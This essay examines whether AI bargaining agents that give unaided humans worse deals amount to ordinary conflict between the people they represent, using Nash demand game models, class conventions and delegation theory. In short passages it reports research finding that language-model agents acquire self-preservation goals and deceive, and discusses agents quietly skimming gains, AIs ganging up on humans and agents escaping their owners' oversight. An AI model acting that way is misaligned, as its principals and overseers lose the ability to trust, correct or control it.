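# Does AI discrimination against humans reduce to conflict between the people AI agents represent?

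## The objection and the bargaining model behind it

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision, and some of them now bargain over prices. As they spread, more of their bargains will be with people who have no agent of their own. One worry is that AI agents may come to treat these people worse than they treat other AI agents. A common objection is that this bias would not be a new kind of conflict, because the agents work for people and whatever one person loses to an agent goes to the person it represents.

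Suppose a used car is worth $9,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, who has sent an AI agent to negotiate, so the two sides have $1,000 to divide. The owner bargains in person and sells for $9,300. If the owner had sent an AI agent instead, the buyer's agent would have settled at $9,500, so bargaining in person cost the owner $200. This looks like an AI acting against a human, but it also looks like a buyer getting a better deal at a seller's expense, which is ordinary in bargaining.

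The example is invented but realistic. *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (Smith, 2025) describes CarEdge, an American company whose AI agents email and text car dealers for customers who pay $40 for a month's access. Its chief executive says customers save more than $1,000 on average. By May 2026 the company had handled over 100,000 negotiations between its agents and humans, according to CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026). The same article reports a sale with an agent on each side. Chris Hudson, general manager of the Subaru dealership that made the sale, believes it was the first of its kind. That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that such sales already make up about half a percent of the car market.

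### Principals, agents and tags

Economists call someone who acts for another party an agent, and that other party the principal. The terms carry over fairly well to software. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes automated negotiation as a field concerned with agents that negotiate "on behalf of self-interested principals". The principal can be a person or an organisation. The objection applies most naturally to a faithful delegate, meaning an agent that pursues its principal's interests as the principal would on reflection and hands over whatever it wins. An unaided person is someone who bargains without an AI agent, as the car's owner does.

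Sometimes the principal overrides its AI agent. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, described how a dealer's chatbot offered Zack Giacomelli enough for his BMW X3 to pay off the loan on it. The dealer soon called to revoke the offer. Cases like this make the objection attractive, because Giacomelli had been dealing with a machine but it was the dealer who rejected the price.

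An agent can treat people and AI agents differently only if it can tell them apart. A tag is a visible mark, such as "human" or "AI", that a party can base its behaviour on. Hudson's dealership now has one, because he wrote software that routes enquiries from AI agents and human customers into separate systems. Nothing suggests that the two groups get different prices there, but they could. Before he wrote the software, he had used a CarEdge agent on his own sales staff without telling them. They spent four hours on the deal without knowing that they were talking to a machine, so they could not have quoted it a different price for being one.

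A class convention is a stable pattern in which parties with one tag get more than parties with another. A class interest is a stake that members of a group share because they belong to it, and that gives them reason to favour one another. Much of the dispute is over whether a class convention needs a class interest to motivate it.

### How a class convention can arise

The usual model for dividing a gain of this sort is the Nash demand game, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. Two parties each claim a share of a pie. If the claims add up to no more than the whole, each party gets what it claimed. Otherwise both get nothing. In a simple version the only possible claims are 30, 50 and 70 out of 100. In the car sale each point is worth $10, and the payoffs, with the seller's first, are these:

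| | Buyer claims 30 | Buyer claims 50 | Buyer claims 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller claims 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Seller claims 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Seller claims 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three of the nine outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own claim. They are the even split and the two lopsided splits, 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. The outcome for the owner who sold for $9,300 is in the top right corner. Holding out for 50 would not have helped the owner, since claims of 50 and 70 end in no sale.

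The table does not show which equilibrium a whole population will settle on. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reports that a central finding of evolutionary work on the game is that the even split is more likely to evolve than the unequal ones. Visible differences between the parties complicate that result.

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a population whose members meet in random pairs and play the game with these three claims. Each member remembers what its last several opponents claimed. It takes the frequency of each claim as the probability that its next opponent will make it, then chooses the claim with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, it chooses a claim at random instead.

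Let p30, p50 and p70 be the shares of remembered opponents who claimed 30, 50 and 70. Claiming 30 always yields 30, while claiming 50 yields an average of 50 × (p30 + p50) and claiming 70 yields an average of 70 × p30. So when more than 40 percent of remembered opponents claimed 70, a modest claim of 30 yields more on average than a fair claim of 50.

The model then gives half the agents a light tag and half a dark one. The tags reflect no underlying difference, since all agents have the same memory capacity and follow the same rule. But each agent now records an opponent's tag along with the claim, and when it meets a dark opponent, it consults only its memories of dark opponents.

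Suppose the labels are "human" and "AI" instead of light and dark, and a person remembers ten AI opponents, of whom five claimed 70, three claimed 50 and two claimed 30. The person's expected payoffs from claiming 30, 50 and 70 are 30, 25 and 14, so the person claims 30. An AI agent remembers ten people, of whom six claimed 30, two claimed 50 and two claimed 70. Its expected payoffs from the same claims are 30, 40 and 42, so it claims 70. When the two meet, the AI gets 70 and the person gets 30, and each gains another memory that supports making the same claim again. Neither is hostile to the other, and both might well share evenly with their own kind.

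Axtell and colleagues ran this model from different starting states, with 50 members of each tag, a memory of 20 opponents and a one-in-five chance of a random claim. In one run, sharing was roughly equal within and between the groups after 150 rounds. In another, after 225 rounds, members shared equally within each group, but dark members claimed 70 and light members claimed 30 in dealings between the groups. In a further run, after 260 rounds, dark members again dominated, and light members could not agree among themselves, with some claiming too much and others too little. Equal sharing is the most stable state in the very long run if memories are long enough, the population is large enough and errors are rare enough, but reaching it can take an immense amount of time.

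The simulation differs from a market with AI agents in several ways that bear on the objection. Its members keep what they win instead of bargaining for a principal. Nothing in it determines which group does better, so people could as easily be the ones who claim 70. It also makes everyone equally competent, whereas in real car sales, as Smith notes, consumers buy a car every three to five years, while CarEdge's software negotiates constantly and draws on six years of pricing data. A gap between what people and AI agents get may therefore come from skill alone, without any convention.

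*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) changes how the members learn. Each member keeps a running score for each of its own three possible claims instead of tracking what opponents claimed. It adds the profit from each bargain to the score of the claim it made, and all the scores shrink by a fixed fraction from one bargain to the next. The probability of picking a claim with score J is e^(βJ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all three claims, where β sets how closely choices follow scores. This rule replaces the fixed rate of random errors, so a member whose experience clearly favours one claim will hardly ever try another.

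Two results differ from those of the original model. The 70 to 30 pattern between tagged groups is now permanent, whereas in the original it was long-lasting but temporary. Populations also reach it only if they start out biased towards it, and never did so from random, unbiased starts. Weisbuch concludes that this kind of learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it in an equal society, and cites wars and invasions as events that have supplied the initial bias.

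In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, Poza (2011) replicated Axtell and colleagues' original model in detail and examined possible biases in it. If Axtell and colleagues are right, a run of early chance encounters could be enough to put people and AI agents on unequal terms. On Weisbuch's account, something has to favour one side first, for instance a generation of agents that happens to bargain harder with people. However, neither learning rule describes how a language model bargains.

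*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews experiments in which populations of actual language models played a game about agreeing on names. The models reached shared conventions without central coordination and developed collective biases that the individual models did not have. The paper cautions that the experimenter supplies the stakes in such experiments, so the outcomes largely follow from the payoffs and do not reveal what stakes, if any, the models bring with them. This gives the objection some support, since the only stakes identified in these experiments came from a person.

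### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. AI agents act for people.
2. What acts for others has no interests of its own.
3. Without interests of their own, AI agents have no class interest.
4. So every AI bias against humans is only one principal's advantage over another.

The last line is the reduction. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, because sources usually give only parts of it.

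Support for line 1 is easy to find. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), wrote that the organisations that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values implicit in what the AIs do. Legal rulings can also support line 1. Air Canada had in effect suggested that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A 2024 ruling, quoted in the car magazine The Autopian, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its site.

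The headline of HBS AI Institute's *AI Won’t Replace Humans*, about the Harvard professor Karim Lakhani, makes a popular claim similar to line 4. It goes on to predict that humans with AI will replace humans without it. On that view, the rivalry is between people. Hanson's argument is more relevant. He considers the fear that AI will worsen familiar evils, including the "othering" of humans, by which he means marking out a group for suspicion or exclusion. He grants that AI may empower those who make such things worse, but replies that AI "just doesn't seem to be the fundamental problem here".

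Line 2 needs the most charitable reading. Estate agents act for others and still have interests of their own, so an AI agent cannot lack interests just because it acts for others. The line has to mean, more narrowly, that an AI agent has nothing to pursue except what its principal has given it. Hanson, who supplies much of line 1, would not agree. He expects some AIs to extract what economists call agency rents, the benefits that agents take for themselves when the people they work for cannot see exactly what is going on.

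The objection can still hold despite some problems there, because line 3 has other support. Clever people have interests and could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because cleverness gives them no common cause. AI agents might likewise each want something and still have no reason to side with one another.

The step to line 4 is less secure. It infers that if AI agents have no class interest, a bias against people is just one principal's advantage over another. This assumes that a group can lose out only because somebody stands to gain. But the light members of the simulated population ended up with 30 although nobody in it cared about tags.

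### Four readings of "reduces to"

Whether the claim is true also depends on what "reduces to" means. In the car sale, it could be a claim about who gains from the lower price, who wants unaided sellers to be paid less, what causes the lower price, or who could stop it.

The objection is most plausible as a claim about gains. If the buyer's agent faithfully represents the buyer, the buyer saves the $200 that the owner loses.

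A buyer can gain from discrimination without wanting it. The buyer here asked for a cheap car and may not know that the price depended on whether the seller came in person. Economists who study discrimination are used to separating motive from outcome. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic 2023) defines discrimination as different treatment of ostensibly equal parties "based solely on their observable identities", a definition that doesn't mention motive. The survey covers theories based on prejudice, theories based on beliefs about groups, and theories of social norms and institutions that need neither. In a 1995 model that it covers, unprejudiced employers gain from a bias they never wanted. Other employers refuse to hire Black workers or will hire them only at a discount. Those workers then have less to gain from searching further, so they accept lower offers, and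 the unprejudiced employers can pay them less.

The reduction is hardest to defend on the causal reading. The sales at $9,300 and $9,500 involve the same car and the same buyer, who wants a low price in both. Both also involve a conflict between buyer and seller, so that conflict cannot explain the $200 difference. Something about bargaining in person explains it, whether the tag or a difference in skill. A defender of the reduction can reply that the tag is a proxy for some fact about the principals, for instance that owners who send no agent tend to be poorer and under more pressure to sell. That may be true in a given market, but it would need evidence.

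Who could stop the bias depends on whether it is a quirk of one sale or a class convention. If it is a quirk, the buyer can tell the agent to pay everyone alike, just as Giacomelli's dealer could overrule a chatbot. Under a convention, that instruction costs the buyer $200, and every other agent still claims 70 from the next person who turns up alone. The owner can do even less, because an owner who holds out for 50 does not sell the car. Third parties, such as the company that supplies the agents or a marketplace that decides whether to show a seller's tag, may have more power over the pattern.

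## The case for the reduction: every gain belongs to some person

In the car sale, the buyer gained the $200 that the owner lost by bargaining in person. A defender of the reduction can base most of the case on this match between loss and gain. If it holds in every bargain, a convention that favours AI agents moves money from some people to others, and people as a whole lose nothing.

### What people lose in total

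Suppose an AI agent and an unaided person would have split a pie of 100 evenly, but a class convention gives the agent 70 and the person 30. Twenty units move from the person to the agent, and what people lose overall depends on where the agent's winnings end up. Let f be the pass-through share, the fraction of an agent's winnings that reaches some human being. Under the even split, people get 50 directly and 50f through the agent. Under the convention they get 30 directly and 70f through the agent. The change in total human payoff is

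(30 + 70f) − (50 + 50f) = −20 + 20f = −20(1 − f)

If all the winnings reach people, f is 1 and the change is zero. If a tenth of the winnings reaches no one, people lose 2 units in total, or $20 on the car. If none reach anyone, people lose all 20 units.

For an agent like CarEdge's, an f of 1 is realistic. The company's agents bargain for buyers, and the money they save stays in the buyer's bank account, so the agent has no chance to keep any of it. CarEdge's fee doesn't lower f either, because it goes to the company and so to the people behind it.

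The fee shows how f differs from agency rents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a blog post that Tom Davidson co-wrote, describes agency rents as economists' measure of what a principal loses. Suppose the company that supplies an agent secretly skims $50 from each bargain. Its customers are $50 poorer, but f is still 1 because the company's owners are $50 richer. The reduction still holds once the owners are counted among the winners. Only winnings that an AI keeps for itself, or spends on something of no use to anyone, bring f below 1.

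The formula compares two deals that both go through. When the two sides claim 70 and 50 of the 100 available, there is no sale, and with f at 1 people lose the whole 100. A settled convention at least avoids this. The formula also treats $200 as worth the same to a rich buyer as to a poor seller. A defender can agree that the seller's loss matters more and still say that this is an ordinary complaint about inequality, one people made long before they had AI agents.

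### Unequal access to agents

Suppose Anna and Ben bargain repeatedly. Each time, one sends an AI agent and the other comes in person. The convention gives the agent's side 70, and f is 1.

If Anna and Ben take turns sending the agent, each gets 70 half the time and 30 the other half, an average of 50, which is the same as they would average with no convention. If Anna always sends the agent and Ben never does, Anna gets 70 and Ben gets 30. Someone who sends an agent to a share r of these meetings averages 30 + 40r, and the two averages always add up to 100.

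The convention disadvantages unaided people just as much in both cases, but someone ends up worse off on average only when Anna has all the agents. The result is inequality between Anna and Ben, with no loss to humans as a whole. Ben needs an agent to put things right, not an alliance of humans against AI.

In a larger market, people like Ben lose more as agents spread. Suppose people are paired at random and split evenly when both have agents or neither does. If a is the share of the population with agents, a person with an agent averages 70 − 20a and a person without one averages 50 − 20a.

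| Share of people with agents | Average with an agent | Average without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 48 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 52 | 32 |

The population average is 50 in every row. The columns always differ by 20 points, which on the car is $200, or five times CarEdge's monthly fee, so anyone who knows about the convention and can use an agent has good reason to get one. Once everybody has one, no mixed meetings remain, and everyone is back at 50, less the fee. The last few people without agents are most at risk, because their average falls towards 30.

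This gives the defender a reply even on the causal reading, where the reduction looked weakest. Every deal in these bargains has a human being on each side, so the tag "human" just marks the people who came without an agent. Ben can change his tag for $40 a month, whereas workers who face racial discrimination can't escape it by changing their race. Some people won't be able to do what Ben can, perhaps because they don't trust the software or have never heard of it. But then they are held back by a lack of access to a useful service, and such access has always been unequal.

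An article on AI and jobs in The New Republic makes a similar argument. It treats robots as capital, warns that capital concentrates where regulation doesn't prevent it, and proposes making displaced workers owners of the capital that replaced them. The article doesn't discuss bargaining, but its remedy is easy to apply there. If AI agents are capital, the way to help Ben is to give him his own agent or a share of the proceeds from Anna's.

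### Why a shared tag is no reason for generosity

AI agents could still favour one another. If they did, they would have something close to a class interest, even if people collected all the money. The defender of the reduction answers that a faithful delegate has no motive to favour other AI agents.

Economists who write about AI agents often treat them as instruments. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe demand for agents as derived demand: people want an agent for what it does for them, as drivers want petrol to get somewhere. In their account, users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt applies the law and economics of principals and agents to AI, with more attention to the risks.

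Suppose Ben now gets an agent. His agent and Anna's carry the same tag, but they are rivals, because every extra point for Anna comes out of Ben's share. If Anna's agent claimed only 30 so that its fellow AI could have 70, Anna would get 20 points less than with an even split, and Ben would get 20 more. A faithful delegate would not do this, just as a lawyer would not deliberately lose a case because the other side had also hired a lawyer.

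Such an agent might still treat people and AI agents differently. The AI agent in the earlier example claimed 70 from a person because most of the people it remembered had claimed only 30. If most of the AI agents it remembered had claimed only 30, it would have claimed 70 from an AI agent too. It uses the tag only to predict what the other side will claim.

Faithful delegates can also cooperate when it benefits the people they represent. Two agents that meet often might quickly settle on an even split, because both principals would lose the sale in a deadlock. The agents of two rival car dealers might keep prices up together at the expense of buyers. This would be closer to an ordinary cartel than to solidarity among AIs, because the dealers would collect the proceeds, and either agent would abandon the arrangement if its own dealer could do better without it.

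### Whether AIs would form a coalition

Most writing on whether AIs would side with one another concerns the fear that they will take over the world, rather than unfair prices. Matthew Barnett, who started the AI company Mechanize, has argued in many online comments that people with this fear overestimate how united AIs are likely to be.

In one exchange, Barnett's opponent used a chess analogy that he attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers human extinction from AI likely. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett replied with a list of questions, including "Why is it a simple human vs. AGI game anyway?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Chess has two sides by rule, but applying the analogy to the world requires grouping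 all humans into one player and all AGIs into another, and Barnett wanted to know what justifies that.

His own forecast is "inter-agent competition and decentralization indefinitely", because although technology has become far more powerful over time, no single agent has ever defeated all the others. He thinks even an AI that could seize the world by force would probably do better to compromise, since compromise is less risky and more efficient. Robin Hanson draws on similar history in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He argues that most innovation has been small and spread across many industries and places, and that most of the world has gained even from the biggest innovations.

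Barnett himself raises one possible exception, human dominance over other animals. He answers that the human species isn't really a unified agent, and that its power comes mostly from technology, which tends to spread rather than stay with its inventor. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a single all-powerful AI. It helps much less against a class convention, because it implies that one group can dominate another without acting as a unit, and a lopsided price needs far less coordination than a coup.

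His remarks on existing products fit the reduction better. He describes ChatGPT as an assistant that works for its user within social norms, not on behalf of humanity, and compares it to Google, which usually gives users the results they want. He thinks market forces already shape the values of commercial AIs and expects this to continue as the AIs become more general. An assistant like this has the same rivals as its user, whatever software those rivals use.

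In more recent comments, Barnett acknowledges that he stands to profit from his views on AI risk, and adds that he formed them before he was in a position to do so. The question about chess is a good one regardless of his financial interest.

AIs with interests of their own might also lack a common cause. The legal scholar Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. If Salib is right, an AI facing a more capable successor is in much the same position as a person, and its natural ally might be a person. This supports the objection's claim that AI agents have no class interest, without assuming that they are faithful to anyone.

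A commenter on Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* makes a good case for the opposing view. The commenter argues that AIs could all gang up on humans without wanting the same thing, just as European colonisers ganged up on native peoples while fighting one another. In the commenter's view, the division between AIs and humans would be a Schelling point, an outcome that parties can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The commenter considers other coalitions less stable, because if all the AIs but one joined with humans against that one, someone else would have to be the next target.

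However, the commenter expects this from AIs that systematically want different things from humans, and faithful delegates by definition do not. The colonial comparison also fits the reduction fairly well. Conquest enriched some people at the expense of others. If faithful delegates ganged up on unaided people, the outcome would be ugly, and their principals would likewise profit at those people's expense.

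Hanson distrusts the habit of treating AIs as a group. In the Quillette essay he describes people who band together against AIs as "othering" them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, splits Hanson's justification into two claims: future AIs will be more like us than the usual story of AI risk suggests, and future humans will be less like us. Both may be true, but they are about what AIs and people will be like in general and don't bear on whether agents in a particular market pay unaided sellers less, which anyone with the sales records could check.

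### What the position has to assume

The case for the reduction depends on three assumptions:

1. Full pass-through. Everything an agent wins reaches some person, so f is 1.
2. Faithful objectives. Each agent pursues what its principal would want on reflection, and nothing else.
3. A principal behind every agent. Some person or organisation directs the agent and receives what it wins.

Full pass-through (f = 1) doesn't require an agent to have faithful objectives, or even a principal. An agent that bargains more ruthlessly than its principal would like may still hand over every cent, and an agent that nobody directs might give all its earnings to charity. The claim about who gains depends only on full pass-through. The argument that a faithful delegate has no reason to favour other AIs also requires the assumption about objectives, and the claim that some person could call a halt requires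 a principal who can give the agent orders.

The writers whose work best supports the reduction do not assume full pass-through. Hanson expects agency rents, and the blog post on the principal-agent literature warns that such rents might let AI agents accumulate wealth and influence. Barnett goes further. In an April 2024 comment in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that AIs with goals of their own will seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, which would mean that they keep some of what they earn.

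Barnett is hopeful about such AIs because he thinks the world is not zero-sum, so people could gain by trading with them regardless of pass-through. Someone who gets 30 from a deal with such an AI is better off than with no deal, even if f is 0. But compared with an even split, people have lost 20. Whether the AI has harmed anyone depends on which comparison one thinks is fair, and the reduction was supposed to avoid that question by showing that the other 20 had gone to some person.

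In a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's Quillette essay, readers argued about his claim that makers and customers roughly choose the values that guide what AIs do. One reader called this claim the crux of the whole disagreement and thought current technology did not let people choose an AI's values. Another replied that people had plainly done so with ChatGPT. That example is a few years old and concerns a chatbot, which had less opportunity than a bargaining agent to act against its user.

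Longer chains of delegation make the assumption harder to satisfy. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which the principal is itself an AI that supervises several others. They call the gap between what the principal intends and what the system does "agency loss", and point to recent evidence that agents built from language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive. A car buyer whose agent hands parts of the job to other agents has to rely on all of them. If one pursues a different goal, the buyer may get a result that nobody asked for, even while receiving all the savings.

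The reduction needs a principal behind every agent. CarEdge meets this requirement, since its customers know that they have hired a negotiator, but the independent AIs that Barnett has in mind would not. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that those with goals of their own can pursue them openly, and Barnett has since described AIs as "a new class of sapient beings". He therefore only partly supports the reduction, because he offers some of its best arguments against a united front of AIs but also expects some AIs to work for themselves.

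Agents that do have principals may operate with little supervision. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider a coming decade in which agents carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. An owner who never checks how an agent bargains still collects the gains, which is enough to support the claim that every gain belongs to some person. The owner may also be liable for what the agent does, as Air Canada found. But an inattentive owner may not know that the agent pays unaided people less, and cannot stop it without knowing.

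## The case against: a class can lose without anyone having a class interest

Even an owner who checks how the agent bargains and dislikes the result has little power over the wider pattern. The defender of the reduction argued that a faithful delegate uses the tag "human" only to predict what the other side will claim, but that use is enough to keep a class convention going. The convention doesn't require any agent to favour other AIs or any principal to want unaided people to do worse.

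### How firmly the convention holds

When every unaided person claims 30 and every faithful delegate claims 70, nobody gains by being the only one to change. Now suppose some people hold out for half. Let h be the share of people who claim 30 from agents, while the rest claim 50. An agent that claims 70 gets nothing from the holdouts, so it averages 70h. An agent that claims 50 gets 50 from everyone. Claiming 70 is better as long as

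70h > 50, or h > 5/7

which is about 71 percent. For people, the 40 percent threshold from the model of remembered claims applies: if the other agents claim 50, a person does better to claim 30 as long as more than 40 percent of agents claim 70.

So the convention survives a lot of dissent. Agents would have no reason to change unless more than 2 in 7 people held out, and people would have no reason to change unless more than 60 percent of agents became fair. Each holdout loses 30 per meeting, or $300 on the car. If the campaign works, everyone gains 20 per meeting afterwards. A holdout would then need two later deals to make up for each lost one, which would take a long time for someone who trades a car every few years. Because people who never held out would gain too, most people would rather let others do it.

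When a principal gives up 20 by telling her agent to claim only 50, the person it bargains with doesn't receive the 20. Under the strict rules of the game, each side gets only what it claimed and the rest is wasted. A real agent could offer the car's owner $9,500 outright, but that wouldn't help the next owner, who will probably meet a different agent. People would need to know which agents are fair to claim 50 safely, and that would require a second tag, such as a badge from the marketplace.

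Making agents more faithful to their principals doesn't help unless the principals want to pay for fairness. A careless agent might let a person have half, but one that diligently seeks the best price will take the 70. So the lack of a class interest doesn't rule out class bias even when agents are faithful, which is the case that best suits the objection.

### Inequity without prejudice

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor made the general case in her 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*. Her *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022) surveys the models behind it, many of which use the same game with claims of 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. She lists three preconditions for inequity, which don't include prejudice: individuals recognise social categories, condition their behaviour on them, and learn to do what benefits themselves. In a 2021 UCI interview, also titled *The Origins of Unfairness*,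 she says that "even without gender and racial biases unfair conventions easily emerge", though she adds that such biases play an important role in real inequity.

A market with AI agents could easily meet all three conditions. Hudson's dealership already sorts AI enquiries from human ones, and a bargaining agent that learns from past deals would meet the other conditions. These conditions don't guarantee an unfair result, though. O'Connor notes that in the model of Axtell and colleagues, two tagged groups most often reach the fair division.

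Unfairness is more likely when the groups differ, for example in what each side gets if bargaining fails, which the game has so far set at zero. O'Connor describes work with Justin Bruner in which the group with the better fallback more often ends up making the high claim. If an agent can fall back on a deal worth 20 elsewhere, claiming 70 averages 70h + 20(1 − h), which is more than 50 when h is above 60 percent. The share of people who must hold out to prevent this rises from 29 to 40 percent. An agent that can negotiate with many sellers at once may well have such a fallback, while an owner who needs to sell this week may not.

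O'Connor also cites a result by Peyton Young, one of the creators of the original model, in which a group with longer memories benefits because it changes its claims less often. Six years of pricing data would give an agent this kind of advantage if the agent used it to form expectations about people.

O'Connor also argues that being a minority can be a disadvantage in itself. Members of a small group meet members of the large group more often than the reverse, so they adapt faster and often settle on the safe, low claim before the large group has settled. If most people acquired agents, those without them would be such a minority. Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, think the book overstates this effect. It depends on the payoffs and on how the groups learn, and in some bargaining games the minority gains instead. They think power and historical precedent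 explain most real inequality better. Their criticism does not undermine the main point, because neither a better fallback nor an early lead gives the members of a group a reason to favour one another.

Fear of punishment can also sustain discrimination. Onuchic describes a model by Pęski and Szentes in which people meet in random pairs and belong to groups that differ only in their labels. They turn down profitable partnerships with outsiders because they expect their own group to refuse to partner with them later if they accept. A faithful delegate facing the same threat would also turn outsiders down, to protect its principal's future business. Its refusals would look like loyalty toward other agents, but they would stop as soon as the threat disappeared.

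### A loss with no winner

Under a settled class convention, the parties at least divide all the money between them. When principals choose what kind of agent to send, they can also lose money that nobody gains.

Suppose Anna and Ben both have agents. Before the agents meet, each principal picks a committed agent, which claims 70 and walks away if it can't have it, or a flexible one, which takes the best deal available. Two flexible agents split evenly. A flexible agent accepts 30 from a committed one, and two committed agents make no deal. The payoffs, with Anna's first, are these:

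| | Ben sends a flexible agent | Ben sends a committed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sends a flexible agent | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Anna sends a committed agent | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Anna wants to commit if Ben is flexible and to be flexible if Ben commits, and Ben's position is the same. If nothing marks out which of them should give way, the equilibrium that treats them alike is a mixed one, in which each commits with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent. A flexible agent averages 50(1 − p) + 30p, and a committed agent averages 70(1 − p). Setting these equal gives

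50 − 20p = 70 − 70p, so p = 0.4

Each principal then expects 42, instead of the 50 they would get if both agents were flexible. Both sides commit in 16 percent of meetings, and when they do, the whole pie is lost. In the car example, the average loss is $160 per meeting.

The pass-through share is 1 here, and each principal gets the agent they chose. An agent can be faithful even if it walks away from a deal its principal would rather accept. Anna chose a stubborn agent because stubbornness benefits her on average, and that benefit would disappear if the agent gave in whenever she wished it would. She can't solve the problem alone, because if she switches permanently to flexible agents, Ben's best response is to commit every time, which leaves her with 30.

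Tags would end the waste. O'Connor (2025) calls them a symmetry breaker. A rule that one group gets more can be efficient because everyone knows who will yield. If AI agents always commit against unaided people and people always give way, no deal fails, so a class convention may look attractive to anyone who counts completed sales. But the person gets only 30, less than the 42 they would get in the mixed equilibrium.

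#### Schelling and Vickers on choosing an agent

The idea behind this game goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. If the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale. The tactic works only if the seller knows about the limit. It fails if the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, because then neither side can accept the other's price and there is no sale.

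Schelling also imagined a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, only members can make final offers, which gives them an advantage over nonmembers. Members are still rivals when they bargain with each other. AI agents could have a similar advantage over people if a buyer can give an agent a price limit that it cannot exceed, while a buyer who bargains in person can always reconsider a "final offer". Sellers would have to believe that the limit was real.

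Vickers (1985) applied this reasoning to companies in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. A monopolist would like to scare off a newcomer by threatening a price war. The threat isn't credible, because once the newcomer has arrived, fighting costs the monopolist more than sharing the market. If the monopolist hands control to a manager who would fight anyway, the newcomer stays out and the monopolist's profits are higher. An owner can therefore do better with an agent whose preferences differ from the owner's.

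When rivals all do this, the advantage can disappear. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini summarise what Vickers and later economists found for two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. An owner who rewards a manager for sales as well as profit earns more than a rival who rewards profit alone, so both owners do it, and both earn less than if neither had. In a simple case with identical products and no production costs, suppose each firm would earn 100 if both managers maximised profit. If only one owner pays a sales bonus, and sets it at the best level, that owner earns 112.5 and the rival earns 56. If both pay such bonuses, each earns 72.

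A defender of the reduction can explain that case. The firms produce more and the price falls by 40 percent, so customers gain from the owners' mistake. Where firms compete on price, owners instead make their managers less aggressive, so prices rise and customers pay for the owners' higher profits. Some people gain in both markets, whereas no one gains when two committed agents fail to complete a sale.

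#### How large the loss might be

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of a bargaining agent as a game in its own right. In their invented example, each side chooses between a strong, costly model and a cheap one, and the second side can also add a tool that looks up market prices. When each side makes its own best choice, both use cheap models, the second side adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23.

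They then use average results from real language models that bargained with one another, with 13 models for each principal to choose from. The equilibrium total is again lower than it could be. If the platform restricts both sides to most of one company's models, the total rises by about 11 percent. If it recommends pairs of models and gives principals vouchers when both sides follow the advice, the total rises by almost 30 percent before subtracting the vouchers, which cost about a tenth of the original total. Something other than stubbornness may cause the loss, and the models are a few generations old. Still, the result supports the point that principals can each choose an agent sensibly and end up with a lower total than they could have had.

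The 42 is probably too pessimistic for parties who know each other, because it is based on the assumption that a committed agent can never back down. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, instead models commitment as a cost of making concessions, and in that model bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. Dealers who meet the same agents every week might do the same, while a private owner selling one car would have less chance to get to know anyone.

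Principals could also commit their agents to fairness. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, possibly because the agent's fixed instructions kept them from reacting emotionally during the game. If a share c of agents insists on exactly 50 and the rest are flexible, an agent committed to demanding 70 gets 70(1 − c) on average, which is less than 50 once c exceeds 2/7. The same proportion of holdouts would break the class convention. But delegation doesn't reliably make people fairer. The same review mentions studies in which it made them more selfish or more willing to cheat.

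### Many agents running one model

Anna's and Ben's agents may be copies of the same software, since a company can run one model as thousands of agents for thousands of customers. Copies on opposite sides of a sale are still rivals, with no common stake. But they have the same dispositions, so if one copy claims 70 from people, the others are likely to do so in similar circumstances. They can share this tendency without having anything to gain from it, just as scales from one factory can all read heavy.

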